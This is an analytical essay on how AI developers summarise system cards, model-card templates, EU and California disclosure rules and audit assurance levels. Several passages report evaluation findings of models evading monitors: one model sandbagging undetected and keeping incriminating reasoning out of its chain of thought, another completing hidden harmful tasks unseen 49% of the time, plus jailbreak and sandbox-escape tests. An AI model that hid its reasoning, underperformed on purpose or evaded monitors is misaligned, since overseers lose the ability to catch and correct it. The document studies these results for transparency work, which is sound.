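The OpenAI and Anthropic summaries don't cover the same subjects. Anthropic puts its conclusion on chemical and biological weapons near the start of its executive summary. OpenAI rates Astra as High for the same risk, but none of the seven points in its summary mentions it, so a reader has to open the full card to find the rating. A reader with only the two summaries could compare the companies on cybersecurity but not on biology. No common rule sets what a system card's summary must cover.

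Both companies do include bad news. OpenAI's fifth point is that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing. Anthropic acknowledges in its executive summary that, in tests where models worked as agents, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

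### From a claim to its evidence

One sentence in Anthropic's executive summary shows how much a summary can leave out without being false. After concluding that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its research scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show AI doubling the pace of its development for a sustained period, Anthropic adds that "external testing produced findings consistent with this determination."

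The card also contains a summary from the tester, METR (2026), which calls its evaluation preliminary. METR tested the model's capabilities over 10 business days of API access, using five tasks that included a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

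These questions are close to the ones behind Anthropic's threshold, so "consistent" is fair. But METR says it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. It also says that it worked under an unpaid agreement, and that Anthropic could review and edit its draft before METR approved the final text. Someone who reads only the executive summary doesn't learn who did the testing, how long it took or what it left out, and could easily take the sentence as outside confirmation that Opus 5.5 is below the threshold. The Transparency Hub names METR but omits the same limits.

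OpenAI's second point, that Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", leaves out different information. In the body of the card, OpenAI explains that the prompts in one of its main tests came from attacking models instructed to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI expected the older models to do badly on these prompts, so part of Astra's lead comes from the design of the test. The next test, in which attackers adapt to the model's answers over several messages, provides better evidence. OpenAI did not use those attackers to train Astra and describes them as quite different from the ones it did use.

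The adaptive test also shows why "more robust" needs a number. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack within a given number of attempts. If, for illustration, each attempt had a 1% chance of working and the attempts were independent, the model would resist all of 10 attempts 90% of the time, but all of 100 only 37% of the time. A company worried about determined attackers needs the rate for many attempts, but the overview gives no rates from this test. The only test figures in its seven points come from a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol.

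### Where the doubts go

A developer that chooses freely what to put in a summary can include good results and leave doubts to the longer documents. In the launch post's opening paragraph on safety, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 has the best scores of any model on its automated behavioral audit and that its alignment testing "still has limits". The low refusal rate appears in the executive summary, one layer down, but without a figure.

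The figure is on the Transparency Hub, but not in the summary of Opus 5.5. That summary reports tests on disordered eating and on attempts to escape a sandbox, the closed-off computer environment in which an agent works. The refusal rates for Opus 5.5 are in the later summary of Haiku 5.5. Anthropic gave each model 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, and 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer.

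| Model | Harmful coding requests refused | Harmful computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6% | 58.9% |

Opus 5.5 is a few points behind the other recent models, a modest weakness. Haiku 4.5 did much worse, so Anthropic's phrase "at the lowest rate" must refer to a comparison without that model or to a somewhat different test. Readers need the figures to know how seriously to take the phrase.

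A more important result has moved in the same way. Anthropic tests whether a model can carry out a hidden, harmful task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. In its summary of Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning, "which is how our monitoring works in practice". In its summary of Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reports that on one test, with the reasoning hidden, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 only 6%.

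Anthropic reasonably leads with the conditions it works under. But if later models reveal less in their reasoning, as OpenAI found with Astra, the 49% figure will become more relevant. Anthropic probably left the figure out of the Opus 5.5 summary because it highlights different tests for each release, not to hide it, since it published the figure a few weeks later. Even so, someone who reads only that summary won't see it.

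A shorter document can be franker than a longer one. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "remains" low. In the plain-language summary, it explains that it had raised the assessment from very low to low in August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests made it less certain. The executive summary, which specialists are more likely to read, doesn't mention this increase.

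Layers can also become inconsistent when a company revises only one of them. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the alignment section of Astra's card to warn that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. In the card's copy of the overview, the third point, that Astra is better aligned than Sol, now has an extra sentence referring readers to that section for the limits of the results, including those caused by the model recognizing that it is being tested. The separate overview dated 3 September still has the claim without that sentence.

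### Two views of one record

Evaluation Cards, the website that matches test results from different sources, avoids this kind of drift by generating both of its layers from the same record. It opens in a summary mode for regulators, policymakers and other non-technical readers. Researchers can switch to a research mode that shows the settings used to produce a score.

Reuel and colleagues show how the wording changes. When a result lacks the basic settings that somebody would need to rerun the test, research mode lists the missing ones by name, such as the temperature. In summary mode the same signal reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Other parts of the page change in similar ways:

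| Item | Research mode | Summary mode |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that disagree | The size of the gap and the settings that differ, for example "Scores diverge by 0.07 across different setups: Temperature, Shot Count" | A warning in ordinary prose |
| Scoring rule | The type of measure, its scale, and the settings of any AI model that graded the answers | One sentence, such as "Higher scores rank higher" |
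| Who reported the score | The tester's relationship to the developer | A plain statement of who reported the score and what risks the benchmark carries |

"Shot count" is the number of worked examples in the prompt. Summary mode also has three fixed notes for each benchmark, covering what it measures, its main caveat and whom it is for.

The team based the two modes on interviews with 12 people between February and April 2026. They were technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy workers from nine organizations in three regions. Almost all of them raised the problem of rerunning tests, and four described difficulty comparing results across models. All the policy interviewees said that people in their field need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The interviews are good evidence that technical and policy readers want different things from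 a page, but 12 are too few to establish how common those wishes are.

The plain wording can also be less accurate than the flag it explains. For an ordinary benchmark, the software checks only for the temperature and the maximum answer length, not for the prompts. If the plain sentence appears whenever the flag does, a tester who published every prompt but forgot the maximum length would seem not to have documented the prompting, while one who recorded both settings but kept the prompts secret would get no warning. "Some settings needed to repeat this test are missing" would be just as easy to read and more accurate.

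Repetition may be a bigger problem. The audit of the site's data found that 96.5% of results lack at least one basic setting, so nearly every page would show the same warning and readers may soon skip it.

Nobody has yet shown that the two modes help people understand results. Reuel and colleagues report favorable comments from their interviewees. One said the cards were better than other ways of reviewing results, and another called the time saved "huge". But people who like a page may still misread it, and these interviewees had helped to shape the project. The team plans usability studies now that the site is running. A useful study would show two groups the same results, each group in a different mode, and ask them questions with known answers, such as whether two scores are comparable.

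### Public and confidential versions

The EU code of practice entitles different readers to different information. The Model Documentation Form has separate columns for the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers, and the Safety and Security Model Report goes to the AI Office. The code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. Downstream providers may be able to get more by contract, since signatories recognize that cooperating with them can include agreements to share information about systemic risk while protecting sensitive details.

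Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summarized version of the framework and of each Model Report if, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information and material whose publication would weaken their safety or security measures. The published version of a Model Report should include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

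The condition at the start is open to interpretation. A company could argue that outsiders don't need its results to reduce a risk, while an independent researcher could argue that nobody can assess the risk properly without them. If a company publishes no summary, the public can't tell whether it judged one unnecessary, used the exemption or neglected its duty.

Published summaries can also mislead readers by omission. Suppose a Model Report describes three weaknesses in a model's safeguards, and the company removes one from the public version because attackers could still use it. If the company then writes "we identified two weaknesses and fixed both", outsiders have no reason to suspect a third. The company could instead write "we identified three weaknesses and fixed two; we are withholding details of the third for security reasons", which keeps the same details secret and gives readers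 a much more accurate picture of the model.

The AI Office receives the confidential version, so it can compare it with the public one. But it has a duty of confidentiality, so it may have to raise a misleading summary with the company in private. Customers who relied on the summary might learn of the problem only if the company corrected it.

### Rules that could keep layers consistent

A list of required items would make two summaries easier to compare. In the Transparency Hub, Anthropic uses its own list, and the part on catastrophic risks covers the same four subjects for each recent Claude model: alignment, automated AI research, known chemical and biological weapons, and new chemical and biological weapons. Readers can compare these from model to model, which they can't do with the tests that Anthropic selects afresh for each release. But a company can also shorten its own list. In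 July, the summary of Claude Opus 5 had entries for where customers can use the model, guidance on software integration, its knowledge cutoff date, and the software and hardware behind it. The September summary of Opus 5.5 has none of these four entries.

California has gone further than the EU code by specifying in law what developers must publish about their risk assessments. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The summaries must cover the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the developers took under their own frameworks. Developers can put all this in a system card, so the law doesn't control what appears in a short overview at the front. It also largely leaves developers to define the risk levels.

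A better list for system cards could borrow the "main caveat" note from Evaluation Cards. For each major risk, a developer would give its conclusion, the strongest result against it, the exact model version, and who ran the tests. This would have put the 49% figure in the Opus 5.5 summary, beside the claim that monitors almost always catch the model. Developers would still choose which result to include, but a reader who found a worse one in the full card could point to a specific omission.

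Links from claims to evidence take less work to add, and companies already use some. OpenAI's separate overview has links in its points on alignment and monitorability, but not for its claims about jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic gives section numbers for the honesty tests in its summary of Sonnet 5.5 and the agentic safety tests in its summary of Haiku 5.5, but its summary of Opus 5.5 gives none for its tests. Evaluation Cards goes furthest by giving every score its five-level path. If OpenAI linked its jailbreak claim to the relevant section, readers could reach the explanation of how it built the test in one click.

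Developers should also date every layer and update them together. The EU code requires a version number, a date and a changelog for changes to frameworks and Model Reports, and OpenAI keeps a public change log for Astra's card. Neither practice ensures that a separate summary is updated when the evidence behind it changes. OpenAI could fix this by generating the standalone overview from the first section of the card, so that both always have the same text.

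Layering by access would benefit most from marking what has been removed. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Measure 10.2 does not require companies to mark what they remove. Under STREAM, an independent body confirms that it has seen what the developer withheld.

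Marking where text was removed doesn't prove that the remaining text is accurate. Someone with access to the confidential version would have to vouch for the public one. METR did something similar when it approved the description of its own tests in Anthropic's card, but it did not vouch for the executive summary's sentence about external testing.

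## Do templates lead to box-ticking

Most studies of templates measure completeness, because counting filled-in fields is far easier than judging the answers. Two early studies describe documents from 2022, most of them for small models that anyone could download. These studies are dated, because ChatGPT and today's long system cards came later, but they show what developers did with a shared template when using it was voluntary.

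### What 32,000 model cards left out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers the 74,970 models on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (about 43%) had a model card, though those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used software to search each card for keywords that mark a standard section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of the 100 most downloaded |
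|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers wrote something about training but skipped limitations and test results. The share of cards with a training section was rising, while the shares with limitations or evaluation sections were falling. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so the decline may come from many casual newcomers joining rather than experienced developers becoming less frank.

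Most of the gaps in model cards are neglect rather than box-ticking, because developers left the sections out altogether. The environmental impact sections are closer to box-ticking. Of the 639 sections, 542 matched the standard text of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and write part of its card. This stock text can still come with a useful number, because the tools also track the carbon emissions from training.

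The other finding is that disclaimers, such as a warning that a model is "not intended for production", appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. A general warning like that fits almost any model, so it probably protects the developer more than it helps the user.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract users. In November 2022, a co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. Each took about 40 minutes to write, and they averaged about 600 words. The team compared the models' weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that got no new card.

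| Batch | Models with new cards | Change in their downloads | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26 | +2.2% (range of uncertainty −1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Second | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, which was also within the three weeks after the second batch, and it should have affected the comparison group too. With only 16 models in the second batch, a few that happened to become popular could account for much of the gain. The experiment gives developers some reason to write a card, but it didn't test whether readers understood the models any better.

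### Prompts that remind people to answer

In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) rated 132 documents: 50 from Hugging Face, 28 from companies, 24 model cards from GitHub, and 30 GitHub documents whose authors didn't mention model cards. They first tried to grade how well each document covered a subject, but the raters disagreed too often, so they switched to 22 yes/no questions about whether the information was there.

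For 18 of the 22 questions, fewer than half of the documents had the information. About a third named uses to avoid, and about a third discussed ethics or bias. Fewer than one in ten explained how the developers had dealt with an ethical problem or gave a measurement of it. Hugging Face displayed each model's introductory file under the label "Model Card" without checking what was in it. On average, those files contained about as much as the GitHub documents that never used the term.

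A document could get a "yes" while telling readers very little. Most got a "yes" for describing the input their model was built for, including a document that only called its model a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is an early language model). A reader couldn't tell from that whether the model suited news, reviews or social media. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, which finds people, bags and faces in images, gives the image size and warns of errors when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels or more than 20% hidden.

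Bhat and colleagues then built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software where data scientists write and run code. It shows the model card's headings beside the code, explains each heading when the user points to it, links to good examples, and warns about empty sections before the user exports the card.

In a test of DocML, 16 people each spent about 40 minutes choosing, changing and documenting a model, half with DocML and half without. They started from a poor model card that contradicted the code in three places. Three of the eight DocML users added something on ethics, such as the model's use of race as an input, and nobody in the other group did.

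The result is fragile. Because of a technical fault, one of those three people couldn't use DocML until the end of the second task. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the same group about one time in five. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a lab study can't properly test this kind of nudge, because they had just reminded both groups about model cards.

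DocML also didn't help people correct the card. Each group had 24 errors to fix, three per person. The DocML users fixed nine and the other group fixed ten. So a prompt may get people to write about a subject they would otherwise neglect, but there was no sign in this experiment that it makes the rest of the card more accurate.

### More cards, but loose counts

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, surveyed the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found that, as of January 2026, 498 had cards and 376 had safety-related fields.

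The second number is probably too high, because the researchers searched for safety content using an overly broad list of keywords. The keywords for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers include every word that begins with "capabilit", so a developer who mentioned a model's "reasoning capabilities" would count as having addressed those dangers. The survey counts 256 models as covering the subject, but the documentation for many of them may not mention weapons at all.

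A model's popularity barely predicted how many safety terms its card contained. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many such terms, while Alibaba's Qwen team used few. This suggests that companies follow their own style and don't respond much to what users want to know. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025) compared ethical guidelines with model cards and found that developers mostly document what a model can do and how reliable it is, and overlook explainability, fairness and user autonomy.

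### The AI Transparency Atlas and its 80%

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, tried to measure the quality of entries as well as their presence. They first compared documents for five frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, with 100 cards from Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names. After software grouped similar names, there were still 97 labels for usage information, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence.

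Mamirov and colleagues found evaluation metrics in over 90% of the 100 cards, counting even superficial mentions, whereas Liang and colleagues found an evaluation section in only 15.4% of the 2022 cards. The samples and methods differ, so the two figures don't form a trend, though some of the difference may be progress.

They then wrote their own template and used it to score 50 models. It has eight main sections worth 100 points in total. Safety evaluation is worth 25 points, critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks 20, training data 15, and energy use 1. For each item, software collects passages through a web search service. Three language models then label the evidence "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

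Mamirov and colleagues report about 80% "compliance" among leading developers. They name xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and a chart adds Meta. They put most providers below 60%. They put smaller providers at 40–65% in one place, and say in another that many of them are below 50%. There are several reasons not to rely on the 80% figure.

The most serious weakness is that no step checks whether an entry is true. If a developer invented a jailbreak success rate and gave a method and a date, the entry could still be labeled "detailed". Mamirov and colleagues also report no comparison of the language models' labels with human labels.

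Using three language models helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. In that case, if each model was right 90% of the time, the majority would be right about 97% of the time. But all three read the same search results, so if the search misses a passage, all three will probably mark it absent.

Mamirov and colleagues describe a template with 23 subsections, but their table of weights lists 36. The weights add up to 100, so the longer list is at least consistent, but a reader can't tell which list the software used.

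They also don't publish how many points "mentioned" earns. If it earns half of an item's points, one developer could score 80% with detailed answers on items worth 80 points and nothing on the rest. Another could score the same with detailed answers on items worth 60 points and vague remarks on items worth 40. Readers would need the score for each item to tell the two apart.

The word "compliance" is also misleading. Mamirov and colleagues took their legal baseline from Annex IV of the EU AI Act, which lists the technical documentation required for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Act has a separate list for general-purpose models such as Claude, and the Model Documentation Form follows that list. A score of 80% therefore doesn't mean a company has met 80% of its legal duties for a general-purpose model.

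The weights also affect the findings on gaps. Across the 50 models, developers lost the most points on deceptive behavior (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety tests (116). Each of these is worth four points per model, so developers could lose up to 200 points on each, compared with 50 on energy use, which is worth one point. The ranking therefore reflects the importance that Mamirov and colleagues gave each subject as well as how often developers skipped it.

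The 80% is a rough measure of how much a web search finds on subjects that three researchers chose. Anthropic, one of the leaders on this measure, finished in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index, which gives much more weight to how a company builds its models.

### The case against fixed templates

Fixed questions encourage stock answers, and language models could produce them with almost no effort. Researchers are already working on this. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) is about having a model write the card, and *MetaGAI* (2026) is a benchmark for model-written cards. If one language model fills in a template and three others grade it, a card could score well before any person has read it.

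A shared template also makes stock answers easier to spot. Liang and colleagues could identify the text from AutoNLP and AutoTrain because it was identical across hundreds of cards. The same evasions are much harder to spot in free-form documents, where they appear in different words and under 97 headings.

Another objection is that developers will write their documentation to score well. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) cites Goodhart's law, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and acknowledges setting a low bar for many points. Each company also chose which of its models was scored, so it could have picked the best-documented one.

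Mamirov and colleagues accept that a developer could concentrate on the heavily weighted sections and neglect the others. They reply that their system rewards specific answers, that its graders judge quality, and that readers will notice selective disclosure when they compare developers or follow one over time. The point about comparing developers is fair, but the point about quality is weaker because the graders can only judge whether an answer looks specific. Raising the standard, as the Transparency Index team did in 2025, probably helps more.

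Categories also become outdated. The Atlas, from December 2025, has 36 items but none for controls on a company's internal use of a model, which became a main heading in OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra nine months later. It also has no item for elicitation.

The last worry is that companies will disclose nothing beyond the required fields. Mamirov and colleagues fear that a worldwide standard would settle at the lowest common denominator. Chae and colleagues cite legal scholars who argue that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people and crowd out more useful information.

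Evidence that templates lead to box-ticking is thin so far. In 2024, companies disclosed more in response to the Transparency Index's questions than they had volunteered. Companies' EU training-data summaries fell below the minimum because they left out the required website lists, so a stricter regulator would have been more useful than a looser template.

Chae and colleagues reply to the legal scholars that model card readers are developers with technical skills, not ordinary consumers. That is reasonable for open-weight models, which people have to install and run, but less convincing for chatbots, whose documentation also matters to parents, schools and hospitals.

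### The case for them

A template makes omissions visible. Hugging Face had told people to write a limitations section under that name, so Liang and colleagues could report that 83% of cards lacked one. Mamirov and colleagues found that varied section names made it nearly impossible to extract and compare information systematically.

A visible omission matters only if a customer, journalist or regulator asks about it. Most developers on Hugging Face left the limitations section out of their model cards and faced no penalty, since the company didn't check the content of cards when people published a model. Bhat and colleagues found that Hugging Face staff had written the cards for a few developers.

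A fixed template also lets readers follow trends. Bommasani and colleagues launched the Transparency Index partly to find out whether developers were becoming more or less open, which nobody can do if the questions change with every document. But they also planned to adjust the indicators as the field changed, and each adjustment makes the trend harder to read. One way to update the questions and still track the trend would be to keep a small core unchanged and, whenever the others change, score every company once on both the old and new versions. This would mean one year of extra work at each revision.

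Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 core fields for the most important models, including intended use, main benchmarks with their exact names, types of training data and known risks. The list is short enough that a regulator could read every answer, and a developer could put anything else in the rest of its system card.

### Questions that are harder to answer emptily

Chae and colleagues tried to design a template that is hard to fill with empty answers. Their safety card is intended for open-weight models, not closed ones such as Astra. It covers which other models shaped the model (for example by generating its training data), how the developer aligned it, how it behaves when people try to misuse it, and what nobody has tested.

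The card's best feature is how it handles missing answers. Many items have a box for "unknown" or "not tested", and the developer must also list known failures and subjects that it tested poorly or not at all. A reader learns more from "not tested" beside leaks of the system prompt than from a blank. But the card has no box for a test that the developer ran and chose not to publish, and it rarely asks for reasons. The EU's training-data template does require providers of older models to justify any gaps.

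Several companies in the 2024 Transparency Index wanted to answer "not applicable" to questions that didn't fit their business, but the scoring allowed only one point or none. A template could offer four choices: answered, not applicable, not tested and withheld. The developer would add a sentence of explanation for any choice except "answered". Developers could easily reuse the same sentence everywhere, but readers would easily notice.

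The card's specific questions vary more in how much detail they require. For attacks on the model's safeguards, the developer gives the test set, the success rate and the most effective type of attack. For self-harm, it only ticks "Refuses explicit self-harm instructions". A model that refuses 95% of such requests and one that refuses 70% could both get a tick, because the card sets no threshold for that item. Benchmark results are optional, so a developer could follow the template without reporting any safety scores.

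*A Sketched Proposal for Interrogatory, Low-Friction Model Cards*, an informal draft on the forum GreaterWrong, goes further in asking questions that a reader can check. It replaces broad headings with narrower demands. The table adds a way a developer could still get around each demand.

| Usual heading | What the draft requires | How a developer could dodge it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | At least three concrete unsafe uses, with reasons | Choose uses that nobody would attempt |
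| Performance | The dataset version, the exact version of the test script, and a code that identifies the test run | Report only the runs that went well |
| Limitations | At least one situation in which the model does worse than a baseline | Choose a situation that hardly matters |

The draft invites readers to suggest ways of gaming it, which more template writers should do. Gaming a template leaves evidence that readers can spot, whereas a vague paragraph about limitations doesn't. For example, if the worst weakness a developer admits is writing poor limericks, readers will probably suspect that it has left out more serious ones. The draft estimates that a first card takes four to ten hours and each update about an hour. This is much longer than the 40 minutes that Liang and colleagues needed, but little compared with the effort of training a frontier model.

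Raw samples, such as those in the EU's Model Report, are harder to fake than summaries. The safety card for open-weight models has none, but this matters less because anybody can download the model and produce their own. The developer's samples matter more for a closed model, because outsiders may be unable to repeat a test that needs the safeguards switched off.

The safety card has fields for its version, last update and next review, which help readers judge whether it is out of date. It applies only to one release, so anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card and may not copy the old one word for word. These fields cover only the completed card, so the template needs its own version number, which each card should record. Then a reader who finds nothing on internal deployment in an older card can tell whether the developer skipped the question or the template didn't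 yet include it.

### Checking whether the answers are true

Even specific questions in a template cannot establish that the answers are true. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that developers have reasons to describe their own models favourably, and suggest outside audits, checks by the hosting platform and tests by the community. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how audits of the leading companies could work, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit supports.

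| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between company documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, test logs and staff interviews | Cherry-picked results and careless safety work | Hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
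| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and the right to examine anything | Most concealment | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

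Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. As of January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

AAL-2 would do the most for templates. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept the company's statements as given. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff about whether practice matches policy. If a company misreported five of 100 tests and auditors reran ten at random, they would have about a 58% chance of missing all five. But the company wouldn't know in advance which tests they would rerun, which should discourage it from misreporting any.

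METR's short evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 is closest to AAL-1 in time and access. If Anthropic's executive summary gave that level beside the phrase "external testing", readers would know roughly how much the testers could have found. But companies could also treat the level as a box to tick, by advertising an "independent audit" without saying it was at the lowest level.

Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to disclose financial ties and to answer to a body modeled on the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Payment is the hardest problem, because an auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues urge the industry to find alternatives to payment by the audited company, but haven't settled on one. Some of the paper's contributors work at organizations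 that test models for developers, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they may benefit from demand for audits.

Two rules proposed for AI audits would also work for templates without a full audit. Under the first, when a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor assumes the worst about what it is hiding, as financial auditors can. A regulator could treat an unexplained blank field the same way, which would make leaving it empty worse for the company than admitting a weakness. Under the second, a certificate lists the model version and safeguards it covers, and lapses or is downgraded when they change materially. Frontier developers change their models often, and researchers haven't agreed on how large a change should count as material, so somebody would have to define this before the rule could work.
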